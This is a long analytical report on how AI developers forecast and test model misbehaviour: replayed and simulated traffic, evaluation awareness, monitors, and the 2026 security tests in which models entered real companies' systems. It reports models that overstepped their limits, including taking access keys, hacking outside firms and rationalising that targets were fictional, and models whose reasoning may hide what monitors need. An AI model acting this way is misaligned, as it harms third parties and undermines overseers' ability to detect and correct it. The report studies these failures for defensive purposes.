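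This is encouraging, because a company can improve its test environment more easily than it can predict what users will do. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar products. If a new model gains the ability to manage people's bank accounts, last month's conversations will contain few requests to do so. Williams and colleagues make the same point about sudden changes in what a model can do. For gradual changes, they suggest using only the most recent conversations, because misbehaviour rates often varied considerably while a single model was in service.

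OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts, but has not always been able to check them. It called the GPT-5.5 forecasts "still experimental" and warned of significant biases. Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that the simulation had changed too much for the company to fairly compare those forecasts with GPT-5.5's real rates. A company can improve its method and still avoid this problem by keeping the old version until it has checked its forecasts.

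For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, OpenAI compared simulations of the new model and GPT-5.5. If the environment distorts both models' behaviour equally, the distortion cancels out. From this comparison, OpenAI predicted about 30% fewer false claims of finished work and 40% more disallowed sexual content, which would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. OpenAI used a 10% significance level and did not correct for testing many categories, so on average one in ten unchanged categories would appear to have changed.

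The simulation found no calculator hacking in GPT-5.6 Sol. Given the forecast for GPT-5.4, that result needs confirmation from real traffic. When OpenAI tested the updated simulation on GPT-5.5, the simulation's median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be explained by chance.

### Whether the model can tell that it is in a test

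Real conversations should also reduce evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness in three ways. A separate copy of the model read each conversation and classified it as real use or a test. A monitor searched the model's written reasoning for statements that the model was in an alignment test. Another monitor searched for "metagaming", which includes any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the answer.

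| Source | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated traffic | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | Almost 100% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Four tests of ability | 99% to 100% | 0% | 0.8% to 29.1% |

The detector easily recognised the traditional tests, largely from obvious signs such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called "solution.py". Its mistakes on real traffic mostly involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

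The results show that replayed conversations lack the signs that let models recognise most tests. They do not establish OpenAI's stronger suggestion, that models do not seem able to distinguish simulated conversations from real ones. The detector judged each conversation separately and never had to choose between a real one and a simulated one. Two sources can receive the same label equally often and still differ in ways that a model could learn.

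The test was also easier than a real forecast. GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations, so the previous replies were in its own style. An unreleased model must continue from an older model's replies, and might detect that it would not have written them. A better test would use conversations from the previous model and ask the new one to pick the simulated conversation from each pair.

Hidden awareness is harder to rule out. The two monitors can find only what the model writes in its reasoning, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The detector avoids this problem by prompting a copy of the model directly, but what the copy can recognise when prompted may differ from what the model noticed while answering.

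An earlier study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, followed the reasoning model o3 through training. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of answers late in capability training to 2.7% in the released model, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not tell whether o3 had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about being graded.

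If a model rarely says it suspects a test, that is therefore only modest evidence that it behaves naturally in a simulation. Comparing the forecasts with its behaviour after release gives stronger evidence. If a model behaved well only when it suspected a test, its misbehaviour rates after release would tend to exceed the forecasts, provided the graders could detect the misbehaviour. GPT-5.4's rates after release were above the forecasts in some categories and below them in others, and the researchers attribute the largest gaps to the test environment.

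### Simulating an agent's tools

Replay is much harder for agents, which may use tools hundreds of times in one task. As in a shadow deployment, the old agent may already have changed the data that the new one needs, and an unreleased model can't safely act on live systems.

OpenAI has another language model simulate the new agent's tools. If the agent tries to delete a cloud folder, for example, the simulator writes a message confirming the deletion, but the real folder is unchanged.

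Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave the simulator four aids:

- The record of the original task lets the simulator return the same result when the new agent repeats an old command. It also helps reproduce accidents such as a lost connection, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.
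- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container, lets the simulator run many commands for real.
- A database of tool calls from other conversations shows the simulator what each tool's output usually looks like.
- Read-only access to network services lets the simulator look up information without changing anything.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a GPT-5.4-based judge a real and a simulated continuation of the same task, in random order. Without the aids, the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four, the rate was 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers also had GPT-5.4 repeat tasks from its own traffic, and it misbehaved at roughly the same rates as in real use.

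These results show that the simulation can fool one judge. The researchers had refined the simulator's instructions against that judge over eight rounds, although they also strengthened the judge. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI later used as the judge, mistook simulated runs for real ones 42% of the time.

The original record is also least useful when the new agent acts differently from the old one. If the old agent asked for permission and the new one searches for a password, the record contains no result for that search. The simulation may therefore be least realistic when the new model behaves in a new way, which is often what the test is meant to find.

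The best evidence that agent simulations predict real behaviour comes from GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation, the model took seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI defines these as actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as turning off a monitoring system. When staff used the model for real work, monitoring showed increases of similar size.

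OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the opposite result for the next model. On 54,218 simulated Codex tasks, the monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol, a reduction of 53%. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, but with so few cases the true reduction could be from about 30% to 70%. In one case, Astra was investigating duplicate notifications when it took a secret access key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission.

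Astra's reasoning also showed evaluation awareness more often, in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI points out that the comparison with the original traffic is imperfect because several models produced it. But Astra and Sol did the same simulated tasks, and the gap between them suggests that a simulation realistic enough for one model may not be realistic enough for the next.

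OpenAI then left out every task in which either model had shown awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Openly stated suspicion is therefore less likely to explain Astra's better behaviour, though unstated suspicion could still contribute. OpenAI gives more weight to the realism test, in which GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the judge, mistook Astra's simulated runs for real ones 42.6% of the time. That result does not show what Astra itself could recognise.

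The UK's AI Security Institute also used language models to simulate tools when it tested Astra on difficult security tasks. Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in the simulation. The institute could not yet say how much these suspicions affected Astra's behaviour.

### What the graders can miss

Every forecast depends on graders, and many graders need to read the model's reasoning. For example, OpenAI counts a fact as fabricated when the model presents it as true even though its reasoning indicates that it isn't. If the reasoning leaves that out, the same reply looks like an honest mistake. Comparing forecasts with real traffic would not reveal these errors, because the same grader would miss the same cases before and after release.

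OpenAI tested its monitor for coding agents on real transcripts that people had already labelled. The monitor identified serious cases 97.6% of the time, but there were only 21 of them, each classified ten times. It also labelled 69% of 63 borderline cases as serious. To imitate an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour, OpenAI removed the relevant category from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still flagged 95% of serious cases as at least a moderate problem, but classed fewer than half as serious. OpenAI's staff mainly reviewed cases marked as serious, so they could have missed many new faults that the monitor had flagged.

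Relying on readable reasoning in this way is riskier with Astra, because OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than earlier models' and that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. Some of its apparent improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore reflect less revealing reasoning. This is a greater concern for deception than for destructive actions, which a monitor can often recognise from the commands alone.

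### Replay by outside auditors

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for consent to publish their chats without identifying details.

The researchers had newer models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations. On average, the forecasts from these conversations were wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The forecasts from these conversations were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would be right half the time.

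*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion study, calls the forecasts surprisingly accurate. That is fair given the age of the conversations, but the errors varied widely, and 95% of forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An auditor could use such a forecast to distinguish a common fault from a very rare one, but not to tell reliably whether a fault's rate had doubled. The WildChat conversations did reveal calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to the real one, even though they were more than a year older than the fault.

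WildChat is least useful for behaviour that involves tools or long tasks. In the six categories most closely connected with agents, errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had only one or two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting.

Outside auditors usually can't see a model's full reasoning. Sheahan and Carroll found that hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty. They also tested the models with OpenAI's full set of safety systems, which an auditor using the API may not get.

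Public conversations allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 look for any misaligned behaviour in the replies. For the 11 models that also had published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated alignment tests, the two rankings were almost identical. Sheahan and Carroll suggest this may be because both methods mostly measure common problems, such as invented facts and poorly judged refusals. Another possible explanation is that ordinary conversations also reveal a tendency towards the serious misbehaviour that Petri's invented scenarios are meant to provoke.

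They also acknowledge that a judge from OpenAI might favour OpenAI's models. Replacing the judge with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so a judge from another company would be a better check.

### Failures too rare to appear in a sample

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily to catch failures that a random sample will probably miss, then correcting the forecast for the heavier sampling.

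Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 involves a payment, and that a model sends the money to the wrong person in one of every 10,000 such conversations. The overall rate is one in ten million. A random sample of a million conversations would include about 1,000 payments and most likely no failures. If the team instead replays 100,000 payment conversations, it can expect about ten failures. Multiplying the failure rate among payments by the share of conversations that involve one gives the overall rate:

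10/100,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

The team would need about 100 million recorded conversations to find that many payments, and would have to know beforehand that payments were risky. The correction could not make up for a risky kind of conversation that the team overlooked entirely.

The approach also misses failures that a new tool makes possible, since no old conversation involves the tool. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend continuing to use tests designed to provoke rare failures. Models usually recognise such tests, but the researcher Igor Ivanov reports building tests for scheming that were indistinguishable from real traffic. If other researchers can reproduce this, developers could test for failures too rare to appear in a replay, without making the test obvious.

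## The 2026 security tests that reached real companies' systems

A test that provokes dangerous behaviour is safe only if the model cannot reach anything outside the test. In 2026, several developers ran security tests that they believed were offline, but errors had left the tests connected to the internet, and the models entered the systems of companies that had no part in them.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) examines four incidents involving Claude models. Each model was playing capture the flag, an exercise in which the player breaks into a fictional organisation's computers to find hidden information. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

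The mistake led to intrusions at outside companies that had never heard of the test. It also made the result hard to interpret, because models were supposed to break into a fictional company, but breaking into a real one is a serious fault. A model that broke into a real company might have been reckless, or it might have believed its testers when they said the target was fictional.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

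The incidents took place in seven test runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

| Model | Runs | What it affected | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | 1 | An outside party's system, including one person's personal information | The model used up its token allowance |
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | One company's user records, some of which the model deleted | The company's system stopped responding (in the run Anthropic studied most closely) |
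| Mythos 5 | 1 | 15 outside systems that installed its malicious software package, and a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | 1 | One company's system | The model recognised a real company and stopped |

Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security skills, had built all the exercises. The models ran without the filters that block hacking in released versions, which is normal in tests of ability. Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular noticed the intrusions at the time.

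Anthropic began looking for incidents in its own security tests only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of a sealed test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review on 23 July, stopped its security tests the same day and found three incidents the next day. It contacted the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it could reach had not detected anything.

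The first search covered 141,006 runs but missed some that also had internet access. In August, Anthropic found the fourth incident, which dated from January, while assembling records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

Before July, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of test records, after the tests had run. A review of a random tenth of the records would have had only a 47% chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of including at least one of the six harmful runs that the first search found.

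### Meta, Google and a British government test

Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test, after an error by its testing partner gave the model internet access, according to Reuters (2026). Irregular was again the testing partner. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reports that it changed the hacked company's internal systems. Meta promised to publish a full account.

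On 18 September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular also ran this test and attributes the incident to the same security problems. Gemini stopped once it identified the companies as real, and *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that the model retrieved no information.

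Google had known about the incidents since the end of July but did not think they required public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). But disclosure can help other developers. Anthropic found its own incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one.

The failure at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was different because AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs across seven models. In ten of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer refused it. AISI has found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm.

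AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the test on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. The ten runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on the open internet, where later agents found and used them.

### Whether the models were misaligned or misinformed

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September it withdrew that judgement, saying it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. It now describes the faults as biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no sign of goals beyond the exercise.

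Mythos 5 is the most worrying case. Early in its run, it reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, then decided that the internet it was using was simulated. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence separately to other copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the evidence came from real systems, whereas the model's reasoning during the run had clearly reached that conclusion for only about 1%.

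The opposing reading is that the models acted on what their testers had told them. Security exercises often include realistic details, so a convincing website does not prove that a test can reach real systems. None of the prompts said which systems were out of bounds, and the real company that Opus 4.7 attacked had almost the same name as its fictional target. Some of the tasks had also become impossible. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried eight times to give up, but a fault in Anthropic's software stopped it from ending the exercise.

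The gap between 79% and 1% does not refute this reading, because the separate copies judged the evidence without the earlier context. Suppose a model trusts its testers enough to think there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the internet is real. A sign that is ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation raises that chance to about 1%. Three such signs raise it to about 50% if they are independent, but an elaborate simulation could reproduce all three at once. So it was reasonable to discount the evidence somewhat.

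The action itself is harder to excuse, because even a 5% chance of attacking real people is a good reason to stop and ask. In one replay, researchers asked Mythos 5 how likely its target was to be real, and it answered 5%. When they asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2% and carried on.

Anthropic tested the two readings by editing the records of the runs, restarting the models from particular points and seeing what they did.

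| Model | What the researchers added | Replays in which the model went on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | More signs of a real system | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
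| Opus 4.7 | A prohibition from the operator | 0% |

The extra signs of a real system raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. Its actions did not become less common, as they should have if a sincere false belief had been their main cause. This is good evidence of recklessness. The plain statement did stop the actions, which suggests that Mythos 5 had treated any remaining doubt as permission. Even then, in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

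Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. The notice mostly stopped it, and most of what remained was only reading. Its fault was that it hardly ever asked who had given permission. When researchers asked it, it always conceded that nobody had.

The internal research model may have stopped by chance. It stopped in only 5.5% of replays from the same point, which weakens Anthropic's suggestion in July that more advanced models might respond better.

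These replays are limited because each one starts partway through a course of action the model had already chosen. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when researchers reminded it immediately before its next step which systems were in scope, and 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

A cleaner experiment would run the whole exercise in a sealed copy of the internet. The testers would randomly assign each run a prompt that says there is no internet access, as the original did, a prompt that says there is access, or a prompt that doesn't mention it. They would keep everything else the same. If the attacks on outsiders mostly disappeared when the prompt said there was access, the original statement would be the main cause. If they continued, the fault would lie mostly with the model.

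AISI's test, which gave agents internet access intentionally, offers a rough comparison. Mythos 5 still took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs, so the misconfiguration at Irregular cannot be the whole explanation. But AISI is not sure how far the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario, and a faulty prompt in some runs led them to think the task had no legitimate solution.

The evidence supports Anthropic's charge that Mythos 5 was reckless more strongly than its charge that the model was biased. The testers' errors explain much more of what the early Opus 4.6 did than of what Mythos 5 did. Because Anthropic is judging its own models and tests, it is valuable that METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to records and staff.

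### What a model does when it thinks nothing is real

Telling a model that a test is simulated can change the result completely. The internal research model stopped in every replay when researchers inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying that the internet was real, but in none when the sentence said that the internet was simulated.

The same problem affects Anthropic's attempt to test newer models. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were fake. This is an improvement, but the simulation did not measure how often either model would attack a company it thought was real.

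Models behaved worse in these tests because they believed nothing was real, whereas the concern with OpenAI's replays was that a model might behave better because it recognised a test. An exercise that testers describe as simulated can still measure hacking skill, which was the original purpose of these tests, but it is a poor measure of how a model behaves when its actions have consequences.

### Barriers that do not depend on the model's belief

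Network isolation would have prevented the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google, whatever the models believed. The network should block every outside connection except the one to the server that runs the model, and the model should be unable to change that rule. Isolation can still fail. OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown flaw, so the most dangerous tests need a second sealed environment around the first. Tests that don't need real software can use simulated tools, which make no outside connections.

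Restricting credentials helps but protects less. Mythos 5 reached the internet using credentials it found inside the exercise, so removing them would have closed that route. But once a model is online, limits on the tester's own accounts do little to protect other people's systems.

A simple check could show whether the test is closed. Before each run, software inside the test tries to contact an outside server that the testers control, and they cancel the run if the message arrives. The check has to cover every machine, because the internal research model reached the internet through the computers it was meant to attack. It also has to continue during the run, because that model went looking elsewhere after its target shut down automatically at 24 hours.

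Someone other than the test's builder should do the check. Sabin reports that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Without that agreement, each side can easily assume the other has closed the connection.

A monitor can make the same mistake as the model it reviews. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews records after a run, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But the same monitor caught the internal research model only because that model wrote about the harm it had caused. A team could run the monitor with and without the model's reasoning, and add an alarm for any connection to an unapproved address, which requires no judgement about what the model believes.

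How quickly developers detect a problem also matters. In *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the security specialist Katie Moussouris criticises the developers for not watching such tests in real time. AISI's general security monitoring, which was not designed for the test, found the problem in three days, whereas Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident.

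Clear instructions and a working way to quit also reduce the risk, though both depend on the model cooperating. When researchers told the internal research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, it quit in every replay within four turns of losing its target.

### Commitments on isolation

Anthropic paused its security tests and added a monitor that blocks an attempted escape before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, admits that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence. It has asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced security filters to commit to these practices:

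- Run tests without internet access by default, and keep the keys to the model's API outside the test environment.
- Verify the isolation before every evaluation, and have the model try to escape under close supervision.
- Confirm that the task has a solution.
- State which systems and actions are allowed, and phrase limits as instructions.
- Monitor each run as it happens, and end it if the model goes out of bounds.

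The advised change in phrasing is small but has a clear benefit. "You should not access the internet" still applies if the network is misconfigured, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false, and a model may then use it to explain away whatever it finds.

Anthropic has resumed external testing under these practices and says it follows them internally. The practices don't require someone independent of the test's builder to verify the isolation, which is a weakness given how these incidents happened.

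AISI now requires a justification for giving a test internet access and is adding tighter network controls and live monitoring. It also says containment should not depend on a model keeping to its limits. Irregular says it has fixed all known problems on its side, and Google says it worked with its testing partner on changes to the process.

The organisations made these commitments themselves. In a letter of 7 August about Meta's incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for US federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose such incidents. The letter has no legal force, but a duty to disclose would have put Google's incidents on record without a newspaper having to report them first.

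## Deciding what runs first when capacity is short: users, safety checks or evaluations

Anthropic and AISI increased live monitoring in response to the security tests that reached outside systems. Monitoring, safety filters, evaluations and shadow traffic all use computing capacity, and at busy hours a service may not have enough for all of them and its users. Its software then deliberately refuses some requests, which engineers call load shedding. Someone has to decide beforehand which requests it refuses first.

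### Google's four levels

Google's *Handling Overload* describes a label called criticality, which tells each server how late to refuse a request. It has four levels.

| Level | Requests that carry it | What their senders should expect |
|---|---|---|
| CRITICAL_PLUS | Those whose failure would seriously affect users | Enough capacity for all expected requests |
| CRITICAL | Ordinary requests from live services (the default) | Enough capacity for all expected requests |
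| SHEDDABLE_PLUS | Batch jobs, which can retry minutes or hours later | Some refusals |
| SHEDDABLE | Work the service can do without for a while | Frequent refusals, and sometimes no service at all |

Each server measures how busy it is, usually by processor use, and has a separate threshold for each level. As load rises, it rejects SHEDDABLE requests first and CRITICAL_PLUS requests last. The same order applies when an internal customer such as Gmail uses up its quota. The server rejects that customer's requests at a given level only if it is already rejecting all of the customer's requests at lower levels.

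When one request triggers others, they inherit its label. Google therefore sets the label as close as possible to the user's browser or phone, and every system further back applies the same ranking. Otherwise, a database might refuse a query needed for a user's page while answering one for a nightly report. In a chat service, a web search run by the model would carry the label of the user request or evaluation that triggered it.

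In a shadow deployment, a copied request would inherit the user's priority label unless the software that makes the copy lowers it. The copies would then compete with users' requests on equal terms when capacity is short.

Criticality is separate from urgency. Search suggestions that appear while someone types are useful only if they arrive almost at once, but losing them does little harm. Google therefore treats them as urgent but "highly sheddable", meaning they can readily be dropped when capacity is short. By contrast, a reviewer may not need the record of an AI agent's actions for hours, but that record must not be lost.

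### Filling spare capacity with interruptible work

Operators buy enough chips for the busiest minutes, so many chips are idle at other times. *HyGen* (Sun, Wang and Lai, 2025) found that the request rate on a Microsoft service could vary threefold within minutes, which is usually too fast for an operator to add and remove servers. The software it describes, also called HyGen, uses the spare capacity for offline requests, which nobody is waiting for, such as summarising documents and running benchmarks.

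HyGen keeps users' requests and offline requests in separate queues. Before each pass through the model, it puts users' requests in the batch and predicts how long they will take. It then adds offline requests until the predicted time reaches a limit. It sets this limit by testing different values against the delay the operator will accept. If users' requests need the memory, it interrupts the offline ones. Its time predictions were off by less than 2% on average.

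In tests on fairly small models, HyGen kept delays within the limits the researchers set, including a maximum slowdown of 5%. A server using it processed up to 3.87 times as much work in total as one serving only users. The gain shrinks as users' traffic approaches the server's capacity.

*Valve* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Tencent and Peking University that was running on 8,054 chips. When a user's request arrives, Valve pauses the offline work on that machine in under a millisecond. The chips are briefly idle between tokens of a reply, and restarting offline work in every gap would cause constant interruptions. Valve therefore waits until the chips have been idle for twice the longest such gap before restarting offline work, so each user's request interrupts it at most once. If users need memory, Valve also takes some from the offline requests, which later have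 to recompute what they lost.

Over one week, offline work occupied the chips 34.6% of the time on average. The amount completed would have needed 2,170 dedicated chips, about 27% of the total. To measure the effect on users, Liu and colleagues replayed ten pairs of real workloads on a test cluster. The wait for the first token rose by less than 5%, and the time for each later token by less than 2%.

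An evaluation that only has to finish by morning could therefore run with little effect on users. But these systems are poorly suited to measuring a busy service. Valve pauses offline work whenever users are active on the same machine, so an evaluation run that way never takes place under their load. HyGen puts user and offline requests in the same batch, but it adds most of the offline ones when the service is quiet. Mixing them also changes the size of users' batches, which can occasionally change an answer.

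The order in which HyGen runs requests can also bias an evaluation. To reuse cached results, it groups offline requests that begin with the same words, and in its simplest form a request with an unusual beginning may wait indefinitely. A team that stopped the evaluation early would have too few results from prompts with unusual beginnings. Sun and colleagues offer a fairer version that also picks the requests that have waited longest.

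### Where five kinds of work belong

Google devised its levels for ordinary software, but they extend to an AI service without much strain. The table gives one reasonable placement.

| Work | Level | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to users | CRITICAL | CRITICAL_PLUS for an agent in the middle of a task |
| Safety filters on those replies | CRITICAL_PLUS | Lower for filters against minor harms |
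| Monitoring after the fact | SHEDDABLE_PLUS, with a time limit | CRITICAL for saving the record |
| Continuous evaluation | SHEDDABLE_PLUS | CRITICAL for a small quota of tests at busy hours |
| Shadow traffic | SHEDDABLE | None |

The service exists to reply to users, and their requests are CRITICAL by default. A task that an agent has half finished should take priority over a new one, because stopping it wastes the work already done and may leave files half changed. Before refusing anyone, a service can give answers that take less computation, as Google recommends for its own systems. A chat service might switch to a smaller model or reduce reasoning, as Anthropic did in Claude Code to save time. Testers should record any such change.

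A safety filter should have higher priority than the reply it checks. Suppose the filter and the model have equal priority, and each independently turns away 10% of its requests when capacity is short. The model then replies to 90% of requests, and the filter fails to check a tenth of those replies. For 9% of all requests, the service must therefore discard a finished reply or send it unchecked. Reserving capacity for the filter avoids this, and the reserve can be small if the filter adds only about 1% to the computing, as Anthropic reports for its newest one.

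Monitoring after the fact means saving a record and reading it later. Saving takes little computing, and nobody can reconstruct a record that was never saved, so saving should get the same protection as the user's request. Reading can wait, but not indefinitely. A monitor that can read only half of the records during an eight-hour peak is four hours behind by the end. That delay is tolerable for a chatbot but long for an agent that can change a customer's systems, so the monitor's priority level should rise when its backlog passes a set limit. A monitor that can stop an action before it happens is a filter and should have a filter's priority.

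Most continuous evaluation compares scores over days or weeks, so a delay of a few hours does no harm. The exception is a test of what users get at the busiest time, which a team has to run at that time and with the same priority label as user requests. If the tests had a lower priority, the service would refuse them far more often than it refuses users, and the team would measure worse service than users get.

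Shadow traffic comes last because losing it only postpones a decision about a release. Uber pauses its shadow models under heavy load. If a team needs to know whether a new model can keep up at the peak, it should add servers for the test rather than raise the priority of shadow traffic, which would take capacity from users.

### Evaluation in the companies' price lists

AI companies already charge customers less for lower-priority requests. OpenAI's *Flex processing* describes a cheaper tier that replies more slowly and sometimes rejects requests, and gives model evaluations as its first example of suitable work. Google's *Flex inference* recommends a similar tier for offline evaluations and for content moderation that can wait several minutes. When ordinary traffic surges, Google may interrupt or drop these requests.

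According to Google's *Priority inference*, the flexible tier costs half the standard price, while the top tier costs 75% to 100% more than standard, and Google does not drop top-tier requests to free up capacity. If a customer sends more top-tier requests than Google's limits allow, Google still answers the excess requests but treats them as standard.

This advice is sensible for comparing two prompts overnight, but not for measuring how quickly a customer's users get answers, because the test would run on a slower tier than theirs. According to Google's *New ways to balance cost and reliability in the Gemini API*, each reply includes a field naming the tier that served the request, and a tester can save it with each result. The guidance covers only customers' work, not how OpenAI or Google ranks its own monitors, evaluations and copied traffic against users' requests.

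### When the filter cannot run

When a filter is unavailable, the service can either send replies unchecked, which is called failing open, or block them, which is called failing closed.

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models with a content filter, but if the filter is down or cannot finish in time, the request still completes without it, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The response carries the usual success code, with an error message in a separate field. Microsoft advises developers to check that field, and an app that ignores it will show people unchecked text when the filter fails. Microsoft also monitors the service for abuse separately, so it may still detect some misuse.

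Google's filter, Model Armor, also fails open when Google's model platform calls it. If the filter is unreachable or has an internal error, the platform skips it, and Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* warns that this can occasionally expose unscreened prompts or replies. Some setup mistakes instead make the request fail, such as using a filter template that doesn't exist in the region that handles the request.

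The software that calls a filter can change what happens when the filter fails. LiteLLM is a gateway that passes an app's requests to various models. By default, it blocks a request if the Model Armor filter returns an error while scanning an attachment, according to LiteLLM's *Model Armor*, though a setting lets the content through. A developer therefore has to find out how the whole chain of software handles a failure. Microsoft's and Google's documents cover services for developers, not the companies' own chat apps.

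The case for failing open is that most requests are harmless. In Anthropic's shadow test, the filter flagged 0.05% of queries. At that rate, if a filter is down while a million queries arrive, failing open lets through about 500 that it would have blocked. Failing closed also blocks the other 999,500, including urgent medical questions.

That argument works for a filter against crude language, which can reasonably fail open. It is much weaker for a filter against help with biological weapons, where one reply could do more harm than an hour without service. The 500 would also soon stop being typical, because people who want a forbidden answer can keep asking until the filter is overloaded, or add to the load themselves. People are therefore most likely to attack a filter against serious harm when it is overloaded.

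A filter with two stages allows something in between. Anthropic's first stage passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage that uses more compute. If only the second stage were overloaded, a service could hold back that 5.5% and answer the rest. A service that fails open should save the unchecked replies for review and count them hourly. An ordinary error chart will not show them if each one is recorded as a success, as at Microsoft.

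### What happens to the measurement when evaluation comes last

Suppose that a team tests its service all day by sending it prompts in proportion to users' traffic. Of that traffic, 40% falls at peak hours, when 5% of replies are faulty because they time out, stop halfway or come from a weaker substitute model. At other times 0.5% are faulty. The true rate is

0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 0.5% = 2.3%

Now the service sheds 90% of the team's tests at the peak. Only 0.04 of the planned tests remain from peak hours, against 0.6 from the rest of the day, and the measured rate is

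(0.04 × 5% + 0.6 × 0.5%) / (0.04 + 0.6) ≈ 0.8%

The team sees about a third of the real problem. The next table also shows what happens if faults at the peak double.

| Share of peak tests that the service sheds | Measured rate, 5% faulty at peak | Measured rate, 10% faulty at peak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 4.3% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 2.9% |
| 90% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| All | 0.5% | 0.5% |

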